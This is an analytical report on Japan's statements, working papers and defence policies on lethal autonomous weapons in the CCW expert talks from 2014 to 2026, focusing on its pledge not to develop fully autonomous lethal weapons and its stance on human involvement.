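# Japan's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the CCW expert talks, 2014 to 2026

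## The Geneva talks and Japan's part in them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without a person intervening after they are activated. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Japan has taken part since the first meeting. Its government says it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that work entirely without human involvement, which it considers necessary under the law of war. It also says states should settle any new rules by consensus within the CCW.

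Throughout the talks, states have argued about which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic proposed three categories based on human involvement, which *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)* (Akimoto, 2019) applies to existing arms. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on a person's command. A weapon with a human "on the loop" picks its own targets while an operator watches and can override it; Akimoto's examples include the American Phalanx ship-defence gun and Israel's Iron Dome. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" operates without human input, and Akimoto wrote in 2019 that no such weapon yet existed.

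In the working paper that sets out its position most fully, Japan (2024) describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can identify and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. Japan's pledge covers only a narrower category in the same paper, fully autonomous lethal weapons, which operate completely without human involvement.

### The convention and its protocols

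The CCW is a framework treaty whose detailed rules are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) trace this design to two general rules of war. One forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the other weapons that by their nature cause needless suffering. The five protocols apply these rules to weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left after the fighting.

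A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention itself has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* by the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026). The blinding-laser protocol had 111 in May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Japan has tried to use this flexibility, suggesting at the parties' meeting of November 2017 that states outside the convention might begin by ratifying only the protocols they found acceptable (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, 2017).

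A binding CCW rule on LAWS would most naturally be a sixth protocol. Kuniko Inoguchi, a legislator from the governing Liberal Democratic Party and a former Japanese disarmament ambassador, proposed one in the Diet, Japan's parliament, in December 2017. Akimoto cites the laser protocol as a precedent because states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle.

The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. The seventh ran from 16 to 20 November 2026.

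### Decisions by consensus

Decisions in the CCW require consensus, which means that no party objects. A state can let through a decision it dislikes, but any one party can block it. The UN General Assembly votes instead. In December 2023 it adopted a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views on LAWS, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), a briefing from Japan's disarmament delegation in Geneva (軍縮会議日本政府代表部). Russia and India were among the four states that voted against it, and either could have blocked such a decision alone in the CCW.

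The rule covers procedure as well as substance. At the Review Conference of November 2026, the parties could not adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document, as 日本時事新聞 reported, does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell who blocked a decision.

### From expert meetings to a group with a mandate

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots. That November, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, the CCW's parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts, which took place from 13 to 16 May 2014. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, calls it the first multilateral meeting on such weapons. Two more meetings of experts followed, in April 2015 and April 2016.

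These three meetings were informal. Diplomats and specialists exchanged views, and reports recorded the discussion. The Fifth Review Conference created a separate body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in December 2016, and it first met on 13 November 2017. The GGE has a mandate, a task that the parties set and can change. Its members speak for governments. States outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend.

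Under its 2016 mandate, the GGE was to explore and agree on possible recommendations. In 2019 the group produced 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans stay responsible for using them. The parties then told it to work on a "normative and operational framework", with recommendations due at the 2021 Review Conference. Japan's ambassador welcomed this decision in *Statement by Mr. Nobushige Takamizawa* (2019). The phrase "normative and operational framework" did not specify what kind of document the group would work towards. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the GGE in its early years, had sorted states' proposals into a binding treaty, a political document such as a declaration, and a clarification of how existing law applies.

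In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE the task that governed the talks until 2026. It was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The "instrument" could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, and the "elements" are what it might contain. This let states work on wording while postponing the dispute over legal force.

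Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists ten days of meetings for the group in 2026, split into two sessions. The group's chair from 2024, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that states revised from session to session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a paragraph in March and still block the whole text in September. No state did so, and the GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In November, the Review Conference extended the group's work to 2028 without opening treaty negotiations.

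### The law the talks start from

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, including new ones. Japan's 2024 paper lists three IHL principles that a weapon's user must observe.

- Distinction: attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. A pilot may bomb an ammunition depot but not the school across the road.
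- Proportionality: an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A commander may not bring down a full block of flats to kill one sniper on its roof.
- Precaution: attackers must take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. If an enemy truck will soon leave a crowded market for an open road, and waiting costs little, they should wait.

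All of these require a judgment about a particular place and moment. With an autonomous weapon, a person may have to make that judgment hours before the strike, or in general terms for a whole class of targets. Much of the Geneva debate is about how early and how general that judgment can be.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, imposes a separate duty before a weapon reaches the battlefield. States that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Before buying a drone that hunts vehicles by their heat, for example, a defence ministry would have to ask whether the drone can tell an army truck from an ambulance. Each state carries out this review itself, so two careful states can reach different answers about the same weapon. Japan says in its 2024 paper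 that each country may choose how to conduct the review, and that governments would benefit from sharing guidelines and good practice.

### Who speaks for Japan

The Foreign Ministry represents Japan in the CCW through a standing mission in Geneva called the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament is a separate negotiating body, but the ambassador posted to it also handles the CCW. Japan already had long experience in the CCW when LAWS came up. The delegation's *Statements Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a dated list of speeches, goes back to 1999, and most of its early entries concern mines and other explosives.

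Four ambassadors have represented Japan in the LAWS talks for most of the period: Toshio Sano in 2014 and 2015, Nobushige Takamizawa from 2017 to 2019, Ichiro Ogasawara from 2021 to 2023, and Tomiko Ichikawa in 2026. At the two GGE sessions of 2024, the delegation's deputy head, Umetsu, gave the statements. These speeches rarely make news abroad, but people in Japan follow some of them. Takamizawa's speech to the GGE on 25 March 2019 was widely awaited in Japan, according to the news report *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019).

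Japan's delegation in May 2014 included officials from the foreign, defence and economy ministries, as well as Heigo Sato, an arms-control scholar at Takushoku University. The economy ministry's presence is consistent with a concern Akimoto finds in Japan's early statements, that rules on weapons might affect civilian robotics. For the 2017 and 2018 meetings, Akimoto lists only foreign and defence officials, plus Sato in April 2018.

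The Ministry of Defense matters most of these, because it would develop or buy any such weapon and its forces would use it. *Initiatives for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, a section of its 2019 white paper, says the ministry sends personnel to GGE meetings "as necessary" and takes part with national security in mind. The section also repeats the pledge on fully autonomous lethal weapons as the ministry's own. This gives the pledge more weight than a diplomat's speech alone could, because the ministry would have to keep it.

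### Japan's texts, 2014 to 2026

Japan has set out its position in statements, working papers and joint papers, which carry different weight, though none binds Japan as a treaty would. A statement is a speech, usually short and often shaped by the day's agenda. A working paper is a written submission with a UN document symbol. In CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.8, "WP.8" marks the eighth working paper submitted to the GGE in 2024, while "MSP" in a symbol stands for the yearly meeting of the parties. A joint paper is a compromise among several governments, so it is better evidence of what Japan could accept than of what Japan would have written alone.

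| Date | Text | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2014 | Statement by Sano | Japan's first position, at the first informal expert meeting |
| April 2015 | Paper on Japan's views on issues relating to LAWS | Written views for the second expert meeting |
| April 2016 | Statement and working paper | Views for the third expert meeting |
| November 2017 | Statement to the parties' meeting | Comments on the GGE's first session and on the CCW generally |
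| August 2018 | Position given at the GGE | Restates the pledge and calls for human control |
| 21 March 2019 | Working paper to the GGE | Japan's approach to six issues, from the definition of LAWS to confidence building |
| 25 March 2019 | Statement by Takamizawa | Speech at the opening of the GGE session |
| 13 November 2019 | Statement by Takamizawa | Response to the 11 guiding principles and the new mandate |
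| 13 December 2021 | Statement by Ogasawara | Speech to the Sixth Review Conference |
| March 2022 | Joint paper, "Principles and Good Practices" | Proposal by six states, which Ogasawara presented on 9 March |
| March 2023 | Joint "Draft articles", CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.1 | Proposed prohibitions and other measures, set out article by article |
| 24 May 2024 | Working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.8 | Japan's fullest statement of its position |
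| 24 November 2025 | Working paper, CCW/MSP/2025/WP.2 | Short paper to the parties' meeting, partly on LAWS |
| 7 September 2026 | Statement by Ichikawa | Speech to the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference |

The 2015 paper is in *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting*, an archive kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The delegation's list of speeches has no entry for 2020, but this is weak evidence that Japan made no statement that year, because the list also omits the speech of 9 March 2022 (Ogasawara 2022, *Statement delivered by Ambassador Ichiro OGASAWARA of Japan*). The list also dates the 2017 statement to 12 November, which cannot be right because the text looks back on a GGE session that opened on 13 November.

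Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined Japan in sponsoring both the 2022 paper and the 2023 draft articles. Poland joined the sponsors of the articles in May 2023. By the time the sponsors resubmitted them as CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.10, the three Baltic states had also joined, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows. Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025, in the version listed as CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.7 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

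Japan wrote the May 2024 paper in response to the General Assembly's request for views and also addressed it to the GGE. The eight-page paper covers the features of LAWS, the law, human involvement, responsibility, risk and legal review. The two later texts are much less detailed. Four of the ten numbered paragraphs in Japan's *Working paper* (2025) deal with LAWS, and the rest cover matters such as mine clearance and the convention's finances. Ichikawa (2026), in *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, says more about LAWS, but mostly praises the GGE's report from the week before and asks that the talks continue in the CCW.

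## The pledge not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons

Japan's pledge grew out of doubt about whether fully autonomous lethal weapons were useful. On 13 May 2014, Sano told the first expert meeting that Japan was "not convinced of the need" for them. This position left Japan free to build them if a need appeared.

In April 2016 Japan's delegation said the government had "no plan to develop robots with humans out of the loop", and added that such robots might be capable of killing indiscriminately. Japan quotes the sentence in a footnote to its working paper of March 2019, *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (Japan, 2019). The remark about indiscriminate killing is ambiguous. It may explain why Japan objects to all robots of this kind, or it may limit the pledge to robots that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, which would have left Japan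 free to develop robots that can.

In the 2019 paper, Japan dropped the reference to indiscriminate killing and stated that it had no plan to develop "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", however accurate. Takamizawa added in Geneva that Japan had not developed any so far, according to *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms*.

In May 2024 Japan wrote that it "does not intend" to develop lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Japan probably did not mean this as a new commitment, because it describes the sentence as one it has "repeatedly stated". The wording does sound firmer than the earlier "no plan", since a government can lack a plan for something it would like to have. The larger change is in the next paragraph, where Japan says that the development and use of such weapons "must not be permitted internationally". Earlier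 versions concerned only what Japan itself would build. In 2019 Japan had gone no further than calling international rules on these weapons "intrinsically desirable".

### What the pledge covers

The pledge applies only to lethal weapons. In 2019 Japan argued that if the rules also covered non-lethal autonomous systems, states would evade them for national security reasons and the rules would lose their effect. It doubted that offensive weapons could be separated from defensive ones, and suggested that the talks deal with "weapons systems designed to directly kill human beings".

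That definition would exclude a machine built to destroy radar sets or enemy drones, even if it sometimes killed people nearby. An anti-tank weapon is harder to classify because it targets a vehicle and kills the crew. The 2024 phrase "with lethal force" seems broader, since it does not depend on the designers' intent. Japan does not say in the 2024 paper whether it has dropped the earlier limit.

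The pledge applies only if the weapon is also fully autonomous. In 2019 this meant that the weapon lacked "meaningful human control". Japan's example of such control was proper operation by someone with enough information about the weapon. By 2024 Japan was warning against any prohibition based only on the degree of autonomy, because autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing. Japan instead considers whether people exercise an "appropriate level of human judgment" and can operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command.

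These additions matter because "completely without human involvement", taken literally, describes almost no weapon, since someone always builds it and someone switches it on. The Japanese wording is slightly different. In its January 2025 briefing, Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (軍縮会議日本政府代表部) uses the phrase 人間の関与が及ばない, roughly "which human involvement does not reach". This fits a weapon that no one directs any longer, even if a person launched it.

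In 2019, Japan also made an exception for highly automated weapons already in service. It said states should not restrict them "because these systems are designed to ensure meaningful human control". Japan assumed this was true of the whole class and offered no way to check it for a particular weapon. The 2024 paper does not include the exemption, and in it Japan accepts that autonomous weapons that can be lawful also need restrictions or other measures to reduce their risks.

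### The fear for civilian robots and AI

Japan also wants narrow rules because civilian machines use the same technology as autonomous weapons. In 2014 it gave the example of Fukushima, where robots could work in parts of the wrecked nuclear plant that were too dangerous for people. In 2019 it cited uses in industry, medicine and disaster relief, and objected to restricting research "on the simplistic ground" that someone could divert the results to lethal weapons.

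The worry is that a treaty could have a "chilling effect" on civilian technology. If it controlled software that lets a machine navigate by itself and recognise people, it would also affect a company that needs that software for robots that search collapsed buildings. The company might face export licences, or lose investors who did not want to be associated with weapons, even though it had broken no rule.

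Japan repeated the argument in its 2024 paper and in the views on military AI it gave the UN in April 2025 (Japan 2025). In June 2026 the Japanese ambassador told a meeting in Geneva that it had become "extremely difficult in practice" to distinguish civilian technologies from those for security purposes (Ichikawa 2026, *Statement by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*).

The risk of harming civilian projects is a good argument against rules on technologies, but a much weaker one against rules on weapons, because a ban on a finished weapon would not restrict rescue robots. Japan drew this distinction itself in 2024, when it said that the talks should be about weapon systems, not "autonomous technologies". Japan does not name a civilian project that the Geneva talks have harmed in any of its three papers.

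### The autonomous weapons Japan does intend to build

In the same 2019 paper, Japan recalled telling the GGE that it intends to develop and operate autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, so its pledge applies only to fully autonomous lethal weapons.

The first reason is that Japan's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, have to recruit from a shrinking and ageing population. Defence Minister Kihara cited this and the need to respond to new ways of fighting as reasons for using AI (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024*, Japan Ministry of Defense, 2024).

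Japan's other reasons concern how well the weapons would work. It argued in 2019 that more accurate strikes could reduce collateral damage, that machines could take over miscellaneous duties in which people make mistakes, and that machines do not tire over long hours. In 2024 it added that autonomous weapons with human involvement can improve compliance with humanitarian law. Japan gives no figures for these benefits. It also cites a counterargument from a 2014 meeting of experts at the International Committee of the Red Cross, that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start or escalate a war. In the 2019 paper, Japan responds only that this calls for "thoughtful discussion".

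### Three weapons under the 2024 wording

Japan does not classify individual weapons in its 2024 paper. The classifications below are an interpretation of the text, and Japanese officials might classify the weapons differently.

The pledge does not cover a supervised ship-defence gun such as the Phalanx, because a person decided to activate it, the crew can intervene, and the captain answers for its use. It is also doubtful whether the gun is lethal in the relevant sense, since it mostly shoots at missiles. It clearly would be if it fired at a piloted aircraft, but humans would still be involved. This supervision is mostly nominal, however, if the crew has only two seconds to react.

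The second weapon is a munition that a commander sends to a bounded area, say ten square kilometres of desert, for thirty minutes. It searches for armoured vehicles, then selects and attacks one without anyone confirming the choice. This matches what Japan means by an autonomous weapon, and the attack would probably kill the crew. Whether the pledge covers it depends on whether the commander's earlier choices count as an appropriate level of human judgment. They probably do, because Japan lists limits on target type, duration and area among the measures for the autonomous weapons that states may keep. Japan could therefore probably build this munition without breaking the pledge.

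Whether a human is still involved becomes less certain as the limits on time and area loosen. If the commander sent the same munition over an inhabited district for three days, the original judgment would be based on very little knowledge of conditions at the moment of attack. Japan does not specify a duration or area beyond which it considers a weapon to lack human involvement.

The third weapon is a group of armed drones that a unit releases, programmed to attack any enemy soldiers they find. There is no boundary or time limit, and no commander can redirect the drones or call them back. The pledge covers this weapon because it kills people, no one judges the particular attacks, and no chain of command can operate it. Japan must mean more by human involvement than a person releasing the drones, because otherwise the pledge would exclude nothing.

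### How firm the pledge is

The pledge is a policy statement, so a later government could withdraw it without breaking a treaty. Japan also gave up little with the 2019 version, because it said in the same paper that such weapons did not yet exist.

Part of Japan's reasoning for the pledge may no longer apply if the technology improves. In 2024, Japan judged that, "at least in the present moment", lethal weapons without any human involvement had "not necessarily reached a stage" of ensuring compliance with humanitarian law. Its other main reason, that people must be accountable for an attack, does not depend on the state of technology in the same way.

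Domestic rules make the pledge somewhat firmer. The Defence Ministry's first general AI policy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), restates the pledge in a section on research into AI equipment. Under the policy, AI supports human judgment, and its users must ensure human involvement. The ministry also lists seven fields in which it wants to use AI, including finding and identifying targets and making unmanned craft more autonomous. It promised separate guidelines to put Japan's international commitments into practice.

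Those guidelines came out on 6 June 2025 as the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025). A project goes through up to three steps:

1. Officials ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability. If it does not, the project is low-risk and the office running it assesses itself. Software that predicts when an engine will need repair would presumably stop here.
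2. If it does, the project needs a legal and policy review before it starts. One requirement, A-1, is compliance with international and domestic law. The next, A-2, repeats the pledge almost word for word. The ministry cancels a project that fails.
3. A project that passes is high-risk and faces technical reviews, for example before design approval and before testing. Reviewers check, among other things, that operators can intervene at the right time and that the design guards against relying too heavily on the AI.

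The power to cancel a project gives the pledge a practical consequence inside the ministry. But the guideline leaves large gaps. It covers research and development, not the purchase of finished foreign weapons or how units use them. It also defines AI as machine learning, so a weapon that chose its targets using rules written by programmers would not fall under this review, although the pledge would still apply.

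The ministry describes A-2 as Japan's "current policy stance" and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should follow. A revision could loosen or tighten the requirement.

Projects that had already begun by June 2025 get "individual responses" instead of the standard procedure. Among these, the ministry's summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025), lists an unmanned combat-support vessel begun in fiscal 2024 and AI for drones begun in fiscal 2022. A third programme, for unmanned ground vehicles, runs from fiscal 2025 to 2027. The uses pictured for these vehicles range from carrying supplies and patients to destroying enemy ground robots. AI that controlled this last function would call for a review because the function is destructive, but it is not obviously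 lethal. The pledge covers only lethal weapons, and that limit could therefore matter for Japan's own programmes.

Another weakness, The Japan Times pointed out, is that the ministry's own officials screen the projects, which makes objectivity a "key challenge". The result also depends on how much AI data private companies disclose, the newspaper noted. Legal experts take part in the legal review, but the technical reviewers are ministry staff who consult outsiders "as necessary". The ministry also has a stake in the outcome. At the *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025), Nakatani said the guidelines were meant to manage risk and to give companies enough predictability that they help put more AI into equipment.

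### Drones and the policy changes of 2026

Japan is spending heavily on unmanned weapons. *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2026) puts the fiscal 2026 budget for unmanned craft, whose uses include targeting and attack, at 100.1 billion yen. The ministry requested 8.9 trillion yen for defence as a whole for the following year, and officials expected the sum to grow once the government adopted new security plans later in 2026, according to *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (ABC News, 2026). These figures do not measure how autonomous the drones are, so they cannot show whether Japan has kept the pledge.

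The military argument for faster decisions has become stronger. *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (Adnkronos, 2026) describes a ministry analysis which found that the United States had sped up its decisions in the fighting with Iran by using AI to select targets and means of attack. An official warned that Japanese and US forces would have trouble working together if Japan's could not keep up. The ministry still called for human involvement while using AI as much as possible.

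On 27 November 2026, Japan's Defence Ministry replaced its 2024 policy with the *Defense AI Vision*, which keeps the pledge (日本時事新聞, *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」*, 2026). The general language about people is stronger. The old policy required human involvement, whereas the new one states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" (The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*, 2026).

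But the ministry also plans to change the role of people from merely checking the AI's output to setting its purpose and the limits of its authority, supervising it according to the risk, and stepping in when necessary, according to 日本時事新聞. This could make human control more meaningful, because someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day may stop thinking about them. It could also let the AI act more often before anyone has checked its output. The ministry will decide in a later plan which missions will have such supervision, and at what stage. The wording of the pledge has stayed the same through the year, but how much human involvement will satisfy it in practice is still undecided.

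### Criticism of a pledge without a treaty

Campaigners have long considered the pledge inadequate. In September 2019 Human Rights Watch called on Japan to act on its statements about human control by helping to open treaty negotiations. Japan had not joined the 29 countries then calling for a ban. Wareham accused it of taking a "back-seat role", and noted that it had supported the treaties against antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch also argued that preventing the use of these weapons would be much harder once countries had produced them.

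The organisation credited Japan with having "no plans" to acquire such weapons, which is more than Japan had promised. In the 2016, 2019 and 2024 versions of its pledge, Japan said it would not "develop" them. Its 2024 call for an international prohibition also covers use, but Japan does not separately promise in that paper not to buy such weapons.

Japanese campaigners have taken the same side since the talks began. The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, a humanitarian organisation, sent its president, Yukie Osa, to the May 2014 meeting to argue for restrictions, as it recounts in *Attending the experts' meeting in Switzerland* (AAR Japan, 2014). By 2019 the association had a seat on the leadership body of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

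Japan's papers contain an answer to this criticism, though they do not name Human Rights Watch. In 2019 Japan wrote that states had no common understanding of "autonomous", "lethal" or the form of human control, so an effective treaty was not immediately possible. In 2024 it said the outcome needed effective rules, "not legal bindingness", and in November 2025 it again asked for "effective rules under the CCW".

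Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and the United States had repeatedly rejected any reference to human control at the August 2019 meeting, and concluded that willing states should negotiate a treaty. Japan, by contrast, believes that rules that leave out the countries most able to build these weapons would achieve little. That is a serious objection to a treaty among willing states, but Japan could still make its own pledge harder to withdraw without waiting for any other state, for example by putting it into domestic law and extending it to purchases.

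## Human involvement and the humanitarian-law test

Japan wants every lethal weapon to keep some human involvement, but international humanitarian law (IHL) has no rule in those words. Japan (2024) concedes this in its May 2024 paper and derives the requirement from rules that IHL does contain. The argument has five steps:

1. IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement.
2. A weapon without it may not work as its users intend, and may harm civilians unexpectedly.
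3. When such a weapon attacks, it may be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible.
4. IHL binds the parties to a conflict, not their machines, and it is people who can answer for breaking it.
5. Lawful use of a weapon therefore requires human involvement.

Japan could have conceded less, because states had already accepted something close to its requirement. In 2019 the GGE agreed that "human judgement is essential" if states are to use these weapons lawfully, though a GGE conclusion does not bind states as a treaty does. Japan and its five co-sponsors included this conclusion in an annex to their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

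The claim that weapons may stray from their users' intentions is about technology, and it supports a rule that weapons must be predictable more directly than a rule that people must be involved. Supervised machines also fail, and a reliable machine might do what its users wanted without supervision. Japan connects the two rules because it considers predictability a prerequisite for human judgment. A commander cannot sensibly decide whether to use a weapon without being able to foresee what it will do.

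The accountability argument applies mainly to individuals. In 2019 Japan assumed that a state would be responsible for violations committed with its autonomous weapons, as it is with conventional ones. If a drone wrongly kills a family, the state that used it is responsible even when no one can tell whether the programmer, the officer who launched it or the general who approved it was at fault. A government could make it easier to hold an individual accountable by naming a responsible officer in advance and keeping good records, but that officer might have made no judgment about the attack.

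Japan's strongest point is that the duties in international humanitarian law fall on people. A commander must use judgement to weigh civilian harm against military gain. The Group of Governmental Experts accepted this in 2019, when it agreed that compliance requires people to make "certain judgements in good faith" from the information they have. The agreement does not settle how long before an attack they must make those judgements.

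It is also unclear whether Japan is applying existing law or proposing a new rule. If lawful use requires human involvement, weapons without it are already illegal and a separate ban only makes this explicit. But Japan doubts only whether such weapons can comply at present, which leaves open that a future one could. Banning such a weapon would go beyond existing law. Japan also justifies its ban by the "unacceptable consequences" these weapons could have, which is a reason to make a rule rather than evidence that one exists. The requirement is therefore best understood as partly new, although Japan does not describe it that way.

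### From "meaningful human control" to "human involvement"

In 2019 Japan called "meaningful human control" indispensable to any lethal weapon and saw an "effective consensus" among states that it was essential. In the 2024 paper, Japan instead referred to "human involvement" and an "appropriate level of human judgment".

Japan said that states use "human control", "human judgment" and "human supervision" each in several senses and disagree about how much human involvement to require. What counts as meaningful may also depend on the weapon, the state of operations and future technology. Japan suggested that states first agree that weapons should be "human-centric" and reflect human intentions, and then work out practical measures by exchanging good practice.

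The terms are indeed confusing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegations at the September 2025 session were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". But Japan's new terms do not solve the problem, because "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and "involvement" is broader than any of the three terms that Japan found ambiguous.

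Much of the substance stayed the same. In both papers Japan wants operators to have enough information about the weapon, and expects the human role to help assign responsibility and correct malfunctions. But the newer wording makes it easier to argue that early human involvement is enough. "Control" suggests that someone can still affect the weapon, whereas a person can exercise judgment once, before launch, and can be involved by approving a list of targets months earlier. Japan had not settled the timing in 2019 either, when it left open which stages of a weapon's life required control.

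Japan had already used other terms in its joint papers. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), which Japan sponsored with the same five states, refers to "human-machine interaction", and the draft articles of 2023 refer to a "responsible chain of human command and control". Neither uses "meaningful human control" as its standard. Japan may have changed its terms to ones its partners could accept, although it does not give this as a reason.

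### The two-part prohibition

In 2024 Japan adopted the two-tier approach, which prohibits weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restricts the others. Japan's proposed ban on development and use has two parts, and a weapon that falls under either would be banned.

- The first part covers weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", inherently indiscriminate weapons, and any others that are incapable of being used in accordance with IHL.
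- The second part covers lethal autonomous weapons that work "completely without human involvement", which lack an "appropriate level of human judgment" and which no responsible chain of command can operate.

The first part restates existing law. A weapon designed to kill civilians, for example, is unlawful however much control its operator has.

The second part can be read in two ways. Its last two phrases may explain what the absence of human involvement means, which leaves a single condition. They may also be further conditions, in which case the ban applies only to a weapon that meets all three.

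The choice between three conditions and one would matter for a drone that chooses where to search and whom to attack, but which an officer can recall at any time. With three conditions, the drone is not banned because it can operate within a chain of command, whereas with one, the lack of human judgment about its attacks might be enough to prohibit it.

Japan's wording allows both readings. The "and" between the last two phrases favours the reading with three conditions, but Japan's pledge uses only the first phrase, which suggests that Japan considers it sufficient by itself. When Japan describes the weapons it approves of, it mentions both human judgment and a chain of command. A weapon with only one of these is neither clearly approved nor clearly banned.

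### Restrictions on other autonomous weapons

For autonomous weapons that can be used lawfully, Japan proposes restrictions or measures to reduce risk. The most important of these cover the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. For example, a weapon might destroy or deactivate itself when its operating time ends, so that an unexploded drone does not remain a danger like a landmine.

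Japan also wants weapons to be more predictable and reliable. It proposes that states minimise bias in AI, monitor abilities that change through self-learning, and train the people who use AI and those who instruct them to use it. Testing and legal review would help find problems before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

These measures address real risks, but Japan does not say how strict they should be. Its wording allows a state to "control or limit, or otherwise affect" the targets, so a very loose limit could satisfy it. Japan also presents restrictions and risk reduction as alternatives, so a state might choose better training instead of a limit on where the weapon can operate.

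### The joint papers of 2022 and 2023

Japan took much of this from its work with the five other sponsors of the 2022 paper, which lists four rules for weapon design. Designers must not make weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. They must also make it possible to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as distinction and proportionality require.

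The rest of the paper mostly describes good practice, such as testing weapons in realistic conditions and giving operators controls they can easily understand. The six states also say that legal reviewers should know a weapon's limitations and planned uses, and should suggest practical ways to keep its use lawful. A state must review a weapon again if a modification significantly changes its use. This requirement matters for AI because a software update could change which objects a weapon recognises as targets.

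In 2023 the same states turned this material into seven draft articles:

| Article | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons incapable of lawful use | Repeats the four design rules, and adds testing, legal review and limits on targets, time and area |
| 2 | Reliance on autonomous functions | Requires good faith and due diligence; whether reliance is lawful may depend on expected performance, the alternatives and urgency |
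| 3 | Distinction | Commanders must intend to strike "specific or potential" military targets, or to deny the enemy a military location; the weapon must be reliable enough for this |
| 4 | Proportionality | Commanders must not order an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm |
| 5 | Precaution | Planners assess steps such as changing the time or place, warning civilians and monitoring the weapon |
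| 6 | Accountability | Covers training, domestic law, the chain of command, and the reporting and investigation of incidents |
| 7 | Legal status | The articles neither create legal obligations nor release states from any |

Article 3 gives commanders considerable freedom because the targets may be "potential", so a commander can launch a weapon without knowing which particular tank it will hit. Article 4 partly limits this freedom, since commanders should consider how many civilians and military targets are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates. Under Article 5, planners may even need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution if it would spare civilians better than the alternatives.

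The draft articles do not contain the second part of Japan's 2024 prohibition. The nearest provision is in Article 1, which forbids designing a weapon for attacks that "would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators". A state could comply by making the officer who launches a weapon legally responsible for everything it does, even if no one exercises judgment about its attacks. Under Article 6, states should deploy these weapons only within a responsible chain of command, but it does not prohibit any type of weapon.

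Japan refers to Article 1 for the details of the first part of its prohibition but cites no article for the second, the ban on weapons without human involvement. That ban is Japan's own position, which the other sponsors did not accept in the articles. They may have been unwilling to accept a ban based on human involvement, or it may have been left out because it went beyond clarifying existing law, which Article 7 makes clear was all the sponsors meant to do.

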